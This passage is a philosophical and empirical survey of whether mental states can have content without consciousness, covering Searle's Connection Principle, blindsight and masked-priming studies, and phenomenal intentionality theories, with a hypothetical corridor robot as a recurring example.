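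Requiring only that some other state with the same content be conscious would also be too weak. A linguist who consciously thinks about a rule of grammar would then satisfy the requirement for every speaker who follows the rule unconsciously. Fodor and Lepore conclude that Searle must mean that the very same unconscious state could have been conscious.

Fodor and Lepore doubt that every unconscious mental state with content could have been conscious. A person with a word on the tip of their tongue often guesses other words with the same first letter, number of syllables and stress. On one explanation, each word has an entry in memory whose activity ranges from 0 to 1, and the person becomes conscious of the word when its entry passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. If the entry for "sextant" is at 0.6, the person makes good guesses but can't say the word, whereas at 0.9 they say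 it. A state's effects help determine what kind of state it is, and these effects are very different. So the state at 0.6 may be one that could not have been conscious, even though it has the same content as the state at 0.9. Fodor and Lepore compare this with a whisper and a shout, which can have the same content although some whispers could not have been shouts.

They admit that this objection is technical, and Searle had a reasonable answer. González-Castán reports in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality* (1999) that Searle replied that he was using "potential" in the ordinary sense in which a substance has the potential to poison someone. On this reading, an unconscious state only has to be able to cause a conscious thought, even if it could not have been that thought itself. González-Castán objects that a seed can cause a tree, but nobody calls a seed an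 unconscious tree.

It is also hard to say which states have the required ability. Searle imagines people whose brains contain the pattern that goes with wanting water in everyone else, but who are built so that they can never become conscious of wanting it. He says they do want water, because the pattern is able to cause the conscious desire and is merely blocked from doing so. But if the pill for observing grammar worked, one could also say that it had removed a blockage, and Searle would then have to accept the hidden rules he wanted to exclude. He needs a way to distinguish removing a blockage from adding a new ability, and the comparison with poison does not provide one.

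### Unconscious causes of behavior

A hypnotist tells a man to crawl around on the floor after he wakes up. The man later does so and says he may have lost his watch there. Searle accepts that the man is unconsciously obeying the hypnotist, and he thinks such explanations work only if we take them literally. But he also holds that, while the intention is unconscious, all that exists is a brain state that could cause a conscious thought with the right aspect.

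If so, the aspect does not seem to help explain the crawling. González-Castán argues that Searle's unconscious states are not really mental while they are unconscious, since Searle gives them no aspectual shape of their own at that time. Searle could reply that abilities often explain things, as when someone dies because a drink was poisonous. But in that case the drink exercised its ability to poison. The man's brain state made him crawl without producing the conscious thought, so its ability to produce that thought does not explain why he crawled. Similarly, if a liquid is both a bleach and a poison, its ability to kill does not explain why it turned a shirt white.

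This is a serious problem because Searle's first step is to count unconscious states as genuinely intentional, partly on the grounds that they explain behavior. If their aspects play no part in the explanation, he has less reason to claim that they have aspects.

Searle denied, however, that rules and inferences are mental if they could never become conscious. He called these the "deep unconscious". In his view, the brain has mechanisms that produce grammatical speech or allow people to judge an object's size, but it does not follow rules in doing so. He wanted cognitive scientists to change their explanations as biologists had done after Darwin. Biologists can explain why a plant turns toward the light without saying that it wants light. The plant turns because of how its cells grow, and natural selection preserved this growth because it helped plants survive.

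Searle may be right about some of these rules, because a description of what a mechanism does is not evidence that the mechanism contains a representation of that description. But his argument is supposed to exclude every such representation, whatever linguists or vision scientists discover. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* answers him with Millikan's function-based theory, which does not require consciousness. On that theory, a state in the visual system can represent an object's distance even if nobody could ever become aware of the state. Searle can use the rabbit example to argue that the state's content would be indefinite, but this is a weaker claim than that it has no content.

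### McGinn on presence to a subject

In 1988 the British philosopher Colin McGinn somewhat hesitantly defended a related view for a different reason. He observed that a conscious experience both represents an object and presents it to someone. A person who sees a laptop is aware of the laptop and, less explicitly, of seeing it. As Kriegel reconstructs the argument, only states that present their objects to a subject in this way have original intentionality, and only conscious states do so. An unconscious state would then be about something only because someone interpreted it, and the chain of interpreters would have to end with a conscious one.

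Some philosophers explain presence to a subject in terms of intentionality. David Rosenthal holds that a state is conscious when the person has another state about it, and that this second state is usually unconscious. If he is right, consciousness depends on unconscious intentionality, and McGinn has the order backward. Kriegel replies on McGinn's behalf that we seem to know this second state from the inside, which would be strange if it were unconscious. He also thinks McGinn's argument has an advantage over Searle's because it could succeed even if presence to a subject had a natural explanation.

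McGinn's description of conscious experience, which seems accurate to many people, does not establish that a state must be present to someone to be about something. Kriegel compares an unconscious belief to tracks in the snow, which carry information about a thief's route whether or not anyone notices them. Unlike tracks, a robot's state can arguably be false if the robot has learned from its own collisions to stop when that state occurs, even if nobody has noticed the state. McGinn would need a further reason to say that this state is about nothing until someone interprets it.

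### A program that could never be conscious

If the Connection Principle is true, a program that could never be conscious has no beliefs, desires or other intentional states. More sensors, a longer history of learning or a larger set of inferences would make no difference. The corridor robot's symbol D would mean dog only because the engineers use it that way, and saying that the robot had mistaken a photograph for a dog would be like saying that water looks for the easiest way downhill. It is less clear how the principle applies to a robot that is not conscious but that engineers could make conscious by adding a part, because the part might either unblock a capacity for consciousness that the robot already had or create a new one.

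Kriegel also discusses a stricter view, which the philosopher George Graham once took seriously, that only conscious states are genuinely intentional. Suppose a fish that isn't conscious detects a whale coming toward it and flees. There may be no fact about whether its brain state carries the information that a whale is coming or that undetached whale parts are coming. On this view, the state has no intentional content, but the information it carries still explains why the fish flees. The fish would behave the same way under either description, so the explanation doesn't require a choice between them.

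One could describe D in the same way, and the indefiniteness would hardly affect whether D is true or false. There is a dog in the corridor exactly when there are undetached dog parts in it, so D is true on both readings if a real dog is there and false on both if there is only a photograph. Philosophers still have to explain why D is not about images or about dogs and foxes together, because those readings can change whether D is true. But if a causal or function-based theory could exclude them, D could be true or false despite the rabbit example.

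Searle would answer that a state without a definite aspect is not a thought. He may be right that a nurse's thought about a dog is more definite than anything in the robot. Some aspects matter to reasoning, such as whether one thinks of Venus as the evening star or the morning star, but a robot can keep those apart with separate symbols. If only a conscious being can think of a dog as opposed to its undetached parts, the robot lacks something that people have, but this would never make it stop for the wrong thing or count a false report as true.

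## Evidence on unconscious meaning in people (1970s to the present)

Psychologists can test whether a person has to experience a state for it to have content, although no experiment can show directly whether the corridor robot's symbol D means dog. They present a stimulus that the person reports not seeing and check whether it affects what the person judges or does. For example, people recognize "nurse" as a word faster after a brief flash of "doctor" than after a flash of "butter", even when they report not seeing the flashed word, so something in them seems to have registered what "doctor" means.

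This conclusion holds only if participants had no experience of the first word, and if its meaning caused the effect rather than, say, its shape. Researchers have disputed both points for decades. The outcome matters most for the strict view that only conscious states are genuinely intentional. It matters less for Searle's Connection Principle, which allows unconscious states to have content as long as they could become conscious.

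### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, can blind a person in part of the visual field. In 1973 Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost asked patients with such damage to guess where a stimulus was in the blind area. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits them with being the first to show that patients could locate things correctly while insisting that they saw nothing.

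A year later, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a patient known as DB and called the phenomenon blindsight. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, DB's eye movements matched the position of a flashed light only weakly, but he could point to a target quite accurately, especially a large one. He was also well above chance at guessing whether he had been shown an X or an O, or a horizontal or a vertical line. Another patient, GY, lost most of the vision on his right side in a traffic accident at the age of eight, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. But in some tests of his blind area, he could tell almost perfectly which way something was moving.

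Most researchers concluded that blindsight patients discriminate between things without any awareness of them. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that the patients have faint, abnormal visual experiences and are very cautious about saying they see something. He relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect a stimulus from how willing they are to report it.

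Suppose a stimulus raises the activity in a patient's visual system by 1.5 units on average, while random noise makes the activity vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit. An unbiased observer would say "yes" whenever the activity rose more than 0.75 units above its average without the stimulus, which is halfway to its average with the stimulus. Phillips reports that GY's threshold in yes-or-no tests was about 2 units higher than the unbiased one. With a threshold of 2.75, the patient in this example would report the stimulus on only about 11% of the trials in which it appeared. But if the researcher asks which of two time intervals contained the stimulus, the patient can choose the one with more activity and will be right about 86% of the time. The same signal produces both scores, so the gap between them does not show that the signal is unconscious.

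In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau reply that caution alone does not explain the results of one experiment with GY. The researchers used weaker stimuli on his good side, which made him do equally well on both sides, but he reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers for both sides, which suggests that he was not more cautious in general about the blind side. His bets matched his accuracy less well on the blind side, as if he knew that he usually did well there but not on which trials.

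Phillips answers that equal scores can hide different experiences. A color-blind driver who goes by the position of the lit lamp may do as well as other drivers, even though the colors look different to him. GY might hesitate to call an odd, faint experience "seeing". Some evidence supports this, because his blind area shrank almost to nothing when researchers asked whether he was "aware" of a stimulus instead of whether he had "seen" it. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) studied another patient, GR, in *Seeing without Seeing?* and also concluded that blindsight was severely degraded conscious vision. Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, but point out that vaguely sensing something there would not help anyone tell an X from an O. This is their best argument, because Phillips's account requires an experience specific enough to guide the answer.

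In a further experiment, researchers asked GY to choose the part of his blind area where a patch of stripes had *not* appeared. When the stripes were strong, he wrongly chose their location on 62% of trials, almost as often as when he was trying to choose it (64%). Phillips suggests that GY chose as usual unless he saw the stripes, which he rarely thought he did. If the researchers were right that he was unaware of them, his state was less like a belief than it first appears. Someone who believes that the stripes are at the top can use this belief to point to the top or to avoid it, but GY's state seems only to have led him to choose the stripes' location, much as D always stops the robot.

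Blindsight is therefore disputed evidence for unconscious content. It also mostly involves simple features such as position, shape and movement, though GY could distinguish some emotional expressions on faces. Researchers use a different method, with healthy volunteers, to test whether unconscious states can carry the meaning of a word or a number.

### The number experiment of 1998

In masked priming, the experimenter briefly flashes a word or number, the prime, between meaningless patterns that make it hard to see. The volunteer then responds to a clearly visible target. In a 1998 study by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, volunteers pressed one button if the target was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Before each target, a prime appeared for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters. Primes and targets were 1, 4, 6 or 9, written as digits or as words.

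*The neural bases of subliminal priming* (Dehaene, 2003) reports that volunteers responded 24 ms faster when the prime and the target were both above 5 or both below it. Brain recordings also showed activity on the side of the brain that prepares the hand they would have used to answer the prime. The volunteers seemed to have applied the instructions to the prime, although they had not seen it.

To check that the primes were invisible, the researchers asked six volunteers to detect them and seven to tell them from random strings. The volunteers were right 56% and 54% of the time, not significantly better than chance. But with so few volunteers, and about a hundred trials each, the tests could easily have missed a slight ability to see the primes.

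In *Number processing outside awareness?* (2021), Zerweck, Kao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 volunteers, who each did 256 trials per task. Priming sped up responses by 11 ms. When asked directly whether the prime was larger or smaller than 5, the volunteers were right 54.1% of the time. This was similar to the 1998 scores, but this time it was reliably above chance.

Zerweck and colleagues also argued that a clear priming effect does not show that people have good unconscious knowledge of the prime. They used birth weight as an analogy. Newborn boys are about 100 grams heavier than girls on average, and the difference is unmistakable in a sample of 3,000 of each. Yet guessing each baby's sex from its weight would be right only about 55% of the time. Likewise, an average over thousands of response times can show a clear effect even if each response time carries very little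 information about the prime.

To make a fair comparison, they turned the response times into guesses by treating the faster half of each person's responses as cases where prime and target matched. These guesses were right 55.3% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 54.1% for direct answers. In two more experiments, they made the primes brighter or showed them for longer, and the direct answers improved more than the priming did. So the priming was not evidence that people knew more about the number than their direct answers showed.

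This objection is strong against the claim that unconscious processing outperforms conscious perception, but weaker against unconscious meaning, because a person who is right 54% of the time may still have no experience of the prime. As with blindsight, researchers have to decide whether guessing above chance shows awareness even when the person sincerely denies it. If it does, the number experiment provides no evidence of unconscious meaning. A stricter study, *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, trained volunteers thoroughly in judging the primes and tested each person separately. It found more priming in three of six people than their direct judgments of the primes could account for, but the primes were arrows, not words or numbers.

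### Meaning or learned responses

Even if the volunteers didn't see the primes, they may have reacted to the primes' shapes rather than their meanings. The 1998 study used the same four numbers as primes and targets. Someone who has pressed the "larger" button a hundred times on seeing a 9 may have linked that shape directly with the button. An unseen 9 could then prepare the same movement without the person having any mental state that means nine.

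Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald showed in 2000 that such links exist. Their volunteers sorted words as pleasant or unpleasant, and the unpleasant words included "smut" and "bile". When the unseen prime was "smile", which contains parts of both, it sped up the unpleasant response. The volunteers had evidently learned to react to fragments of the words. In 2001 Markus Damian found that priming disappeared when the primes were never among the words that volunteers had to classify.

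Other researchers did find priming from new primes. Dehaene describes experiments in which numbers that had never been targets still had an effect. In *Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing*, Greenwald, Abrams and colleagues had volunteers compare two-digit numbers with 55 and found priming from numbers the volunteers never had to classify.

In 2009 Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, in *Mechanisms of Masked Priming*, combined 54 studies. They measured each effect by dividing the average difference in response time by the standard deviation of that difference across people. In Zerweck and colleagues' first experiment, both figures were 11.3 ms, so the effect size would be 1.0. An effect that is large on this scale may therefore be only about a hundredth of a second. The averages were:

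| Type of experiment | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Sorting into categories, all experiments | 0.80 |
| … with primes that were also targets | 1.08 |
| … with primes that were never targets | 0.57 |
| … with small categories, such as numbers | 1.09 |
| … with large categories, such as animals | 0.38 |
| Deciding whether a target is a word, or reading it aloud | 0.47 |

Using new primes roughly halves the effect, which suggests that learned links explain only part of the priming. Among the sorting experiments, the estimated effect for primes with a visibility score of zero was 0.44. This estimate is less certain because it relies on visibility tests, many of which were probably too small to give precise scores.

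Kunde, Kiesel and Hoffmann (2005) proposed that people prepare a response to every number they expect, including those that never appear as targets. A new prime could then trigger a prepared response without anyone processing its meaning. In their experiments, primes outside the expected range had no effect. This explanation is plausible for the digits from 1 to 9, but nobody could prepare a separate response to every animal. It also does not explain the effect of "doctor" on "nurse", since "doctor" and "butter" are both words and would call for the same response. The word forms "doctor" and "nurse" may still be linked only because they often occur together, in which case the priming could occur without anyone registering what a doctor is.

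Dehaene's best evidence for meaning is that people respond faster to a 9 after an unseen 9 than after an unseen 6, although both primes call for the same response. The benefit is just as large when the prime is "NINE", which looks nothing like the digit, and it shrinks gradually as the prime gets further from 9. This suggests a state that tracks quantity rather than shape. Kunde and colleagues, however, found no such gradual effect in their own data. On balance, unseen single words and numbers probably activate something related to their meaning, but only weakly.

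The effect is also brief. *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation* (Greenwald, Draine and Abrams, 1996) reports that an unseen word affects the response to a target only if the target follows within about 100 ms, and that the word does not affect the next trial. The effect also depends on what the person is consciously doing. The Paris Brain Institute's *Unconscious under conscious influence* describes experiments with ambiguous words in which only the meaning that fitted a preceding word had an effect.

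### Sentences, sums and relations

A reasoner has to combine contents as well as register them. Sklar et al. (2012) claimed that people can do this unconsciously. They showed words or numbers to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other, which can keep the words or numbers out of awareness for several seconds, much longer than masking can. Sentences that made no sense, such as "I ironed coffee", entered awareness sooner than sensible ones. Each word is ordinary, so a person has to combine the words to notice that the sentence is odd. People also seemed to say the answer to a three-number sum faster after the sum had been shown to them in this hidden way.

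Later work has not supported the claim about sentences. In 2018 Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues reported ten experiments with larger samples and found no evidence that anyone understood a hidden phrase or even a hidden word. Simple visual features, such as the length of a sentence, did have an effect. That year, Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalyzed the arithmetic data and found the evidence for unconscious sums generally weak.

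Experiments on whether people process the grammar of unseen words have also had trouble ensuring that the words were unseen. *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming* (2025) pooled the visibility tests from these experiments. Taken together, the tests showed that volunteers could identify the supposedly unseen words better than chance, though individual tests were often too small to detect awareness.

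*Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* tested a simpler kind of combination, whether two objects are related. Volunteers were shown a masked pair of objects and then judged a visible pair. When they reported not seeing the masked pair, they could not guess whether its objects were related. Whether the two pairs matched in this respect also made no difference to their speed. They took 1,415 ms when the pairs matched and 1,414 ms when they did not. The data were about 34 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

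A null result like this could hide real effects if some people speed up and others slow down. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (2025) looked for this pattern in 26 null results from eight studies and did not find it, which makes it more likely that the effects are absent.

Some results point the other way. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* reports that people can combine information from two unseen numbers. Scott et al. paired names with professions without their volunteers' awareness. The volunteers were later slower to classify a profession when it followed the name it had been paired with, so they had apparently linked the two. But a person can link "Anna" with "baker" without thinking that Anna is a baker.

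So the evidence for unconscious meaning is fairly good for single words and numbers and poor for sentences and relations. This does not show that all inference is conscious. Masking experiments test whether people can combine things they have never consciously seen, within a few seconds or less. People may be bad at that and still draw unconscious conclusions from what they already know. The woman who found herself believing that her roommate was home, for example, drew on beliefs she had long held and could have called to mind.

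### Conscious people and beings without experience

Everyone in these experiments was conscious. They understood the instructions, watched the screen and had learned to read years before. If an unseen 9 produces a state in them that means nine, then an individual state can have content without being conscious. But this would not show that a being with no experience at all could have such a state.

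Searle could accept every positive result in this section. An unseen prime becomes visible if it is shown for longer. At 80 ms, Zerweck and colleagues' volunteers classified the number correctly about 75% of the time. The state that an unseen prime produces may therefore be of a kind that can become conscious, as the Connection Principle requires. Searle also allowed that brain damage might block a state from becoming conscious, which would cover blindsight. Even philosophers who think that all meaning comes from experience can accept unconscious content if they treat it as derived from conscious states. *Structure of Phenomenally Intentional States* (Vitasovic, 2019) discusses this option.

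Some evidence suggests that the effects of unseen primes depend on conscious states. Dehaene reports that number priming disappeared when the prime and target came at a moment the volunteers did not expect. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* explains his view that people consciously prepare for the task and then apply this preparation to primes they do not see. A ten-dollar banknote in a locked drawer has value although nobody is using it, but it would be worth nothing if nobody had ever used money. Unconscious states might similarly have meaning only because they belong to someone who also has conscious ones.

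A defender of a causal or function-based theory would say that the prime has its effect because of how learning has shaped the person's brain, and that learning could shape a machine in the same way. The experiments do not rule this out either, because people who have learned to read have also read consciously, and researchers cannot separate the effects of learning from those of conscious reading.

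A similar test on a robot would not show whether its internal states have meaning. Engineers could switch on D for 43 ms before the camera detected a dog and might find that the robot braked sooner. That would not persuade anyone who doubted that D means dog, because it would show only that D affects the brakes. Psychologists can learn more from the same kind of result in people because they already know that "nine" means nine to their volunteers. They are asking only whether that meaning can have effects when the person does not notice the word. Whether D means anything is still an open question.

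## Theories that derive meaning from experience (2002 to 2026)

Searle argued that only consciousness can give a thought a definite content, but he did not explain how it does so. Other philosophers have since tried to explain this by arguing that some mental states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them. They call this kind of aboutness phenomenal intentionality. On this view, a person who has the sort of experience people have when they look at a red cube thereby represents a red cube, and this does not depend on causes, functions or interpreters.

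The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), in its revision of May 2026, distinguishes three theses:

- **Strong:** experience constitutes every intentional state. David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici defend versions of this, but relatively few others do.
- **Moderate:** experience constitutes some intentional states, and all the others get their content at least partly from those. Most philosophers in the movement accept this, including Brian Loar, Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Uriah Kriegel, and so did Searle.
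- **Weak:** experience constitutes some intentional states. Charles Siewert and David Chalmers have defended this, and so have many philosophers outside the movement.

Suppose Ann consciously thinks that a dog is in the corridor and then falls asleep, still believing it. On the strong thesis, her belief has no content while she sleeps. On the moderate thesis, it has content derived from conscious states. The weak thesis leaves the question open.

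These positions have diverged further in recent work. In *The Quality of Thought* (2024), Pitt argues that content derived from experience is not really content, which would leave only the strong thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Bourget (2025) accepts the moderate thesis but thinks conscious thoughts involve too little experience to determine everything we take them to mean. Ben White (2026) holds that experience is more basic than aboutness and produces it, whereas Pitt and Mendelovici say the two are identical. The whole approach has had fierce critics, and Pitt recalls hearing Fodor call commitment to any essential link between aboutness and experience "intellectual suicide".

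### What experience presents

Horgan and Tienson (2002) ask readers to attend to their own experience. Someone who sees a red pen on a table sees the red as belonging to the pen, and the pen as at a certain place in a room. If someone seems to see a picture hanging crooked, that experience is accurate only if a picture is there and it is crooked. This condition seems to be built into the experience.

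They say something similar about thought. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about relatives who visit or about going to visit them. They hold that hearing it one way is a different experience from hearing it the other way, even though the sounds are the same. Another of their examples is "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which many people hear as noise until they remember that "dog" can be a verb.

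Their argument concerns phenomenal duplicates, two beings whose experiences are exactly alike throughout their lives. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The duplicates' perceptual experiences present the same things, so they have the same conditions of accuracy.
2. Both duplicates accept what perception presents, and accepting it is the same experience for both. So they share their perceptual beliefs.
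3. Wondering, hoping and thinking about absent things are also the same experiences for both. So they share many other beliefs and desires.
4. Experience alone therefore fixes much of what they think.

The first step is persuasive, though Brie Gertler has objected to a similar argument by Siewert on the grounds that the content might produce the experience, not the other way round. The later steps are weaker. In *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality* (2013), Bailey and Richards find inadequate reason to think that experience determines even perceptual belief. Robert Wilson tried the method on himself and reports the results in *Intentionality and Phenomenology* (2003). He thought that George Bush was president and had images and sounds from a speech. After a short break he had the same thought again, with nothing "distinctly Bush-like" in his experience. Other critics say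 that mental images explain the difference between the two readings of the sentence about relatives. A reader might picture guests on the sofa in one case and a long drive in the other.

Even some supporters of these theories find little content in the experience of thinking. In *Consciousness and Intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) agree that there is something it is like to think about monkeys, but the experience seems to them to contain only a rough gist of the idea of a monkey.

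If every step succeeded, the argument would show that experience is enough for content, but it would not rule out other things being enough too. It therefore supports only the weak thesis, and D could still mean dog because of its causes or its training.

### The brain in the vat again

Putnam used a brain in a vat to argue that thoughts about trees require causal contact with trees. Loar, and later Horgan, Tienson and George Graham, used a similar case to argue that some thoughts don't require such contact. A woman lying on a beach believes that she is lying on a beach, and a computer gives an exactly similar brain in a vat the same stimulation that hers receives. We would naturally say that the brain in the vat has a matching belief and that its belief is false. A belief can be false only if it has a truth condition, so the brain's belief has one, although the brain has never had any contact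 with beaches.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Horgan and Tienson imagine Alfred and Bertrand looking at different barns, each saying "That's an old barn." Alfred's statement is true if his barn is old, and Bertrand's is true if the other barn is old. These are wide truth conditions, which depend on the speaker's surroundings. But in another sense, both statements are true under the same condition, that the speaker is looking at a real barn and it is old. Horgan and Tienson think experience by itself fixes this narrow truth condition.

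If a being had our experiences but no contact with cats, its "cat" thoughts would have narrow truth conditions, because they would present the world as containing small furry animals that meow. They would lack wide truth conditions, because they would not refer to any actual species. Putnam could therefore be right that his brain in a vat never refers to trees, even if it thinks that something tall and leafy is in front of it. Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, similarly identifies a thought's content with how the thinker conceives of things. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) objects that Horgan and Tienson are not clear enough about which kind of content experience is supposed to determine.

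Wilson objects that intuitions about envatted brains already depend on a theory, and that opponents will not share them. The example also doesn't favor experience over internal causal roles as what fixes narrow content, because the brain in the vat shares both with the woman's brain. Kriegel's *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* separates the two with the case of a disembodied soul that has experiences just like ours in an otherwise empty world. If the soul thinks some of what we think, experience is enough for those thoughts without any neurons. But it is hard to be confident about what such a soul would think, or whether one could exist.

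At most, these cases show that a conscious being can have thoughts without causal links to what the thoughts are about. They leave open whether such links could give a machine meaningful thoughts.

### Whether only experience makes content definite

Horgan and Graham have a more ambitious argument, which would count directly against the robot. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, sets it out in steps, roughly as follows:

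1. There are definite facts about what people believe and mean.
2. The physical facts do not fix them.
3. If the physical facts do not fix them, only the experience of thinking could.
4. So the experience of thinking fixes them.

The "experience of thinking" here means something beyond sensations, emotions and mental images. The second step rests partly on Quine's rabbit parts and partly on an example that Saul Kripke published in 1982. Kripke defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. For 60 and 70, plus gives 130 and quus gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, it is hard to say what makes it true that they meant plus rather than quus. If the threshold is set above any number the person could ever work with, no answer they would give could show which operation they meant.

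This example bears on truth more directly than the rabbit parts do, because the two readings give different results for large sums. Suppose the corridor robot counts deliveries in a memory cell that goes up to 255 and then starts again from 0. If it adds 200 and 100, the cell shows 44. That is a mistake if the robot's symbol means plus, but not if it means an operation that returns to 0 at 256. The engineers meant plus, but the circuit alone fits both readings equally well.

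Mendelovici and Bourget give a related argument against the view that causal roles inside the head fix content. Suppose a robot has names for a dog called Rex and a cat called Felix, and a symbol DOG. One can swap the two animals throughout the interpretation without changing which sentences are true:

| | Usual reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| REX names | Rex | Felix |
| FELIX names | Felix | Rex |
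| DOG applies to | Rex | Felix |
| DOG(REX) | true | true |
| DOG(FELIX) | false | false |

If every other predicate is swapped in the same way, all the logical relations between sentences stay the same, so they cannot determine which reading is correct. A camera could settle which is correct if Rex's arrival switched on REX and Felix's did not. Mendelovici and Bourget accept that links to the world might help here, but argue that such links sometimes supply the wrong content.

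Pautz, who is sympathetic to the movement, thinks the argument from definiteness fails. Its defenders have neither refuted the many physical proposals one by one nor given a general reason why all must fail. Sensory experience, combined with causal roles, might make thoughts definite without any special experience of thinking. It might also be a basic fact, with no further explanation, that people think of one thing and not another. And some beliefs, such as those about electrons, may be less definite than they seem.

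Pautz also imagines people who are like us in body and sensory experience but lack the experience of thinking. One of them sees a tomato, says that it is a tomato, feels hungry and says that food would be good. It is hard to deny that this person believes there is a tomato and wants food. These people would also insist, as Horgan and Graham do, that their thoughts obviously have definite contents. If Horgan and Graham are right that definiteness comes from the experience of thinking, these people are mistaken, so such insistence is weak evidence that a person's thoughts have definite contents.

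The argument also needs an account of how experience makes content definite. Galen Strawson's answer, which Pautz quotes, is "It just can." White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, calls earlier claims of this sort "largely programmatic" and offers a more specific account based on attention and Gestalt principles, the rules by which people see separate elements as belonging together. This might explain why a nurse sees a dog and not an arrangement of attached dog parts, since she sees the head, legs and tail as one moving thing. But software can also group parts of an image into a single object and follow it from frame to frame. If grouping makes the content more definite, White's supporters still have to explain why the grouping must be conscious.

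### The wrong content for colors

Mendelovici and Bourget think causal theories go wrong even where they give a definite answer. When people see a ripe tomato, their experience tracks, roughly, the tomato's disposition to reflect light with a wavelength of about 650 nanometers. But the experience presents a vivid, warm quality that does not seem to be a disposition or to concern wavelengths. Two things with different properties cannot be identical, so they conclude that the experience does not represent what it tracks. They make the same argument about heat, sweetness and moral value.

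One reply is that these are two ways of representing a single property, just as people can think of the same liquid as water or as H₂O. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that this might explain why nobody can infer one description from the other, but not why the property should be vivid under only one of them. A defender of a causal theory could instead say that the experience is vivid, not the color it represents, much as a photograph can be glossy without showing anything glossy. Mendelovici and Bourget think people would have no reason to accept this correction except to save the theory. That seems hasty, since anyone who thinks physics fully describes the surfaces of tomatoes has a reason to look for such a correction.

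The argument is about experiences. A robot's color sensor presents no warm quality that the wavelength could fail to match, so its symbol could mean that a surface reflects light of a certain kind. The argument may show that causal theories misdescribe human color vision, but it gives no reason to think that the symbol D cannot mean dog.

### Beliefs nobody is thinking about

Ann's belief is the main difficulty for the movement. In a dreamless sleep she still believes that a dog is in the corridor, but she has no experience of believing it, and most beliefs are like this most of the time. Cognitive scientists also describe unconscious states, such as those in early vision, as representing things. Defenders of the moderate thesis have proposed three ways such states could get their content from experience.

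On Searle's proposal, Ann's belief is about a dog because it could cause her to think consciously about a dog. Christopher Peacocke objects with the case of people whose conscious thoughts about women are fair but who consistently behave in sexist ways. It is natural to say that they have sexist beliefs, though these do not show up in their conscious thoughts.

Loar and, separately, Horgan and Tienson appeal to functional links: Ann's belief gets its content from its connections to many other states, some of them conscious. Pitt reports that Horgan and Graham compare the conscious states to "anchor points" that limit how the other states can be interpreted. This view handles the sexist better, because an interpretation must also fit behavior. But as Horgan and Graham recognize, more than one interpretation may fit, which is the same problem they raised for physical theories.

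Kriegel proposes that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the facts about experience and the physical world. It need not exist, because the content depends only on what it would consciously think if it did. The proposal has the advantage of explaining beliefs and unconscious vision in the same way. Pitt objects that different possible interpreters might ascribe different contents, perhaps even inconsistent ones.

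Pitt objects to all three proposals on more basic grounds. He argues that if content consists of experience, a state without experience cannot acquire content through its effects, its connections or anyone's interpretation. In the same way, being interpretable as being in pain is not the same as being in pain. He accepts that even language has no meaning apart from people's experience of it.

Pitt also raises a problem for the view that unconscious states can have content only in conscious beings. Suppose a creature that is never conscious has a state exactly like one of Ann's unconscious states. He asks why Ann's state should have content when the creature's does not. This objection would be decisive if content depended only on what a state is like in itself. But a defender of the moderate thesis can reply that content also depends on relations, just as two women can be exactly alike although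 only one is an aunt.

Pitt considers two ways to explain what unconscious states do. Some might involve experiences the person is unaware of, and he thinks blindsight may be an example. Others might have no content at all but still lead to one another in the order that good reasoning requires, as the strings "D" and "D → B" lead to "B" under any interpretation. The second suggestion is coherent, but it implies that sleeping people have no beliefs with content, which is a serious drawback for a theory of belief.

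Mendelovici and Bourget make this kind of theory easier to accept. They define intentionality using conscious thoughts and visual experiences as examples, and admit that this is a choice of terminology. If they had included ordinary beliefs among the examples, they would probably have to classify their view as one on which beliefs have derived content. They also accept that unconscious states track things, have functional roles and represent in a looser sense. So part of the disagreement about D is over what to call its relation to dogs. A function-based theorist can say that D is false when a fox triggers it, because D has failed to perform its function, without claiming that D is like a conscious thought in any other way.

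### Experience as a kind of representation

Fred Dretske and Michael Tye explain experience in terms of representation, instead of deriving representation from experience. On their representational theory of consciousness, what an experience is like depends on what it represents. Seeing red differs from seeing green because the two experiences represent different colors. They explain representation by links to the world. According to Pautz, Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and Tye holds that it represents what it would vary with in optimal conditions. If they are right, the brain alone does not determine what an experience is like.

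On this theory, experience depends on representation and not the other way around, so D could mean dog in a robot that has no experience. But on some versions, there are other things the robot could not represent. According to Mendelovici and Bourget, a pure version holds that representing the right content is enough for experience. If so, a robot without experience could not have any state with the content of a visual experience, however good its camera was. Most defenders avoid this result by adding a requirement, such as that the state play a particular role in the system. They have a separate reason to add one, because states in early vision seem to represent things nobody is conscious of.

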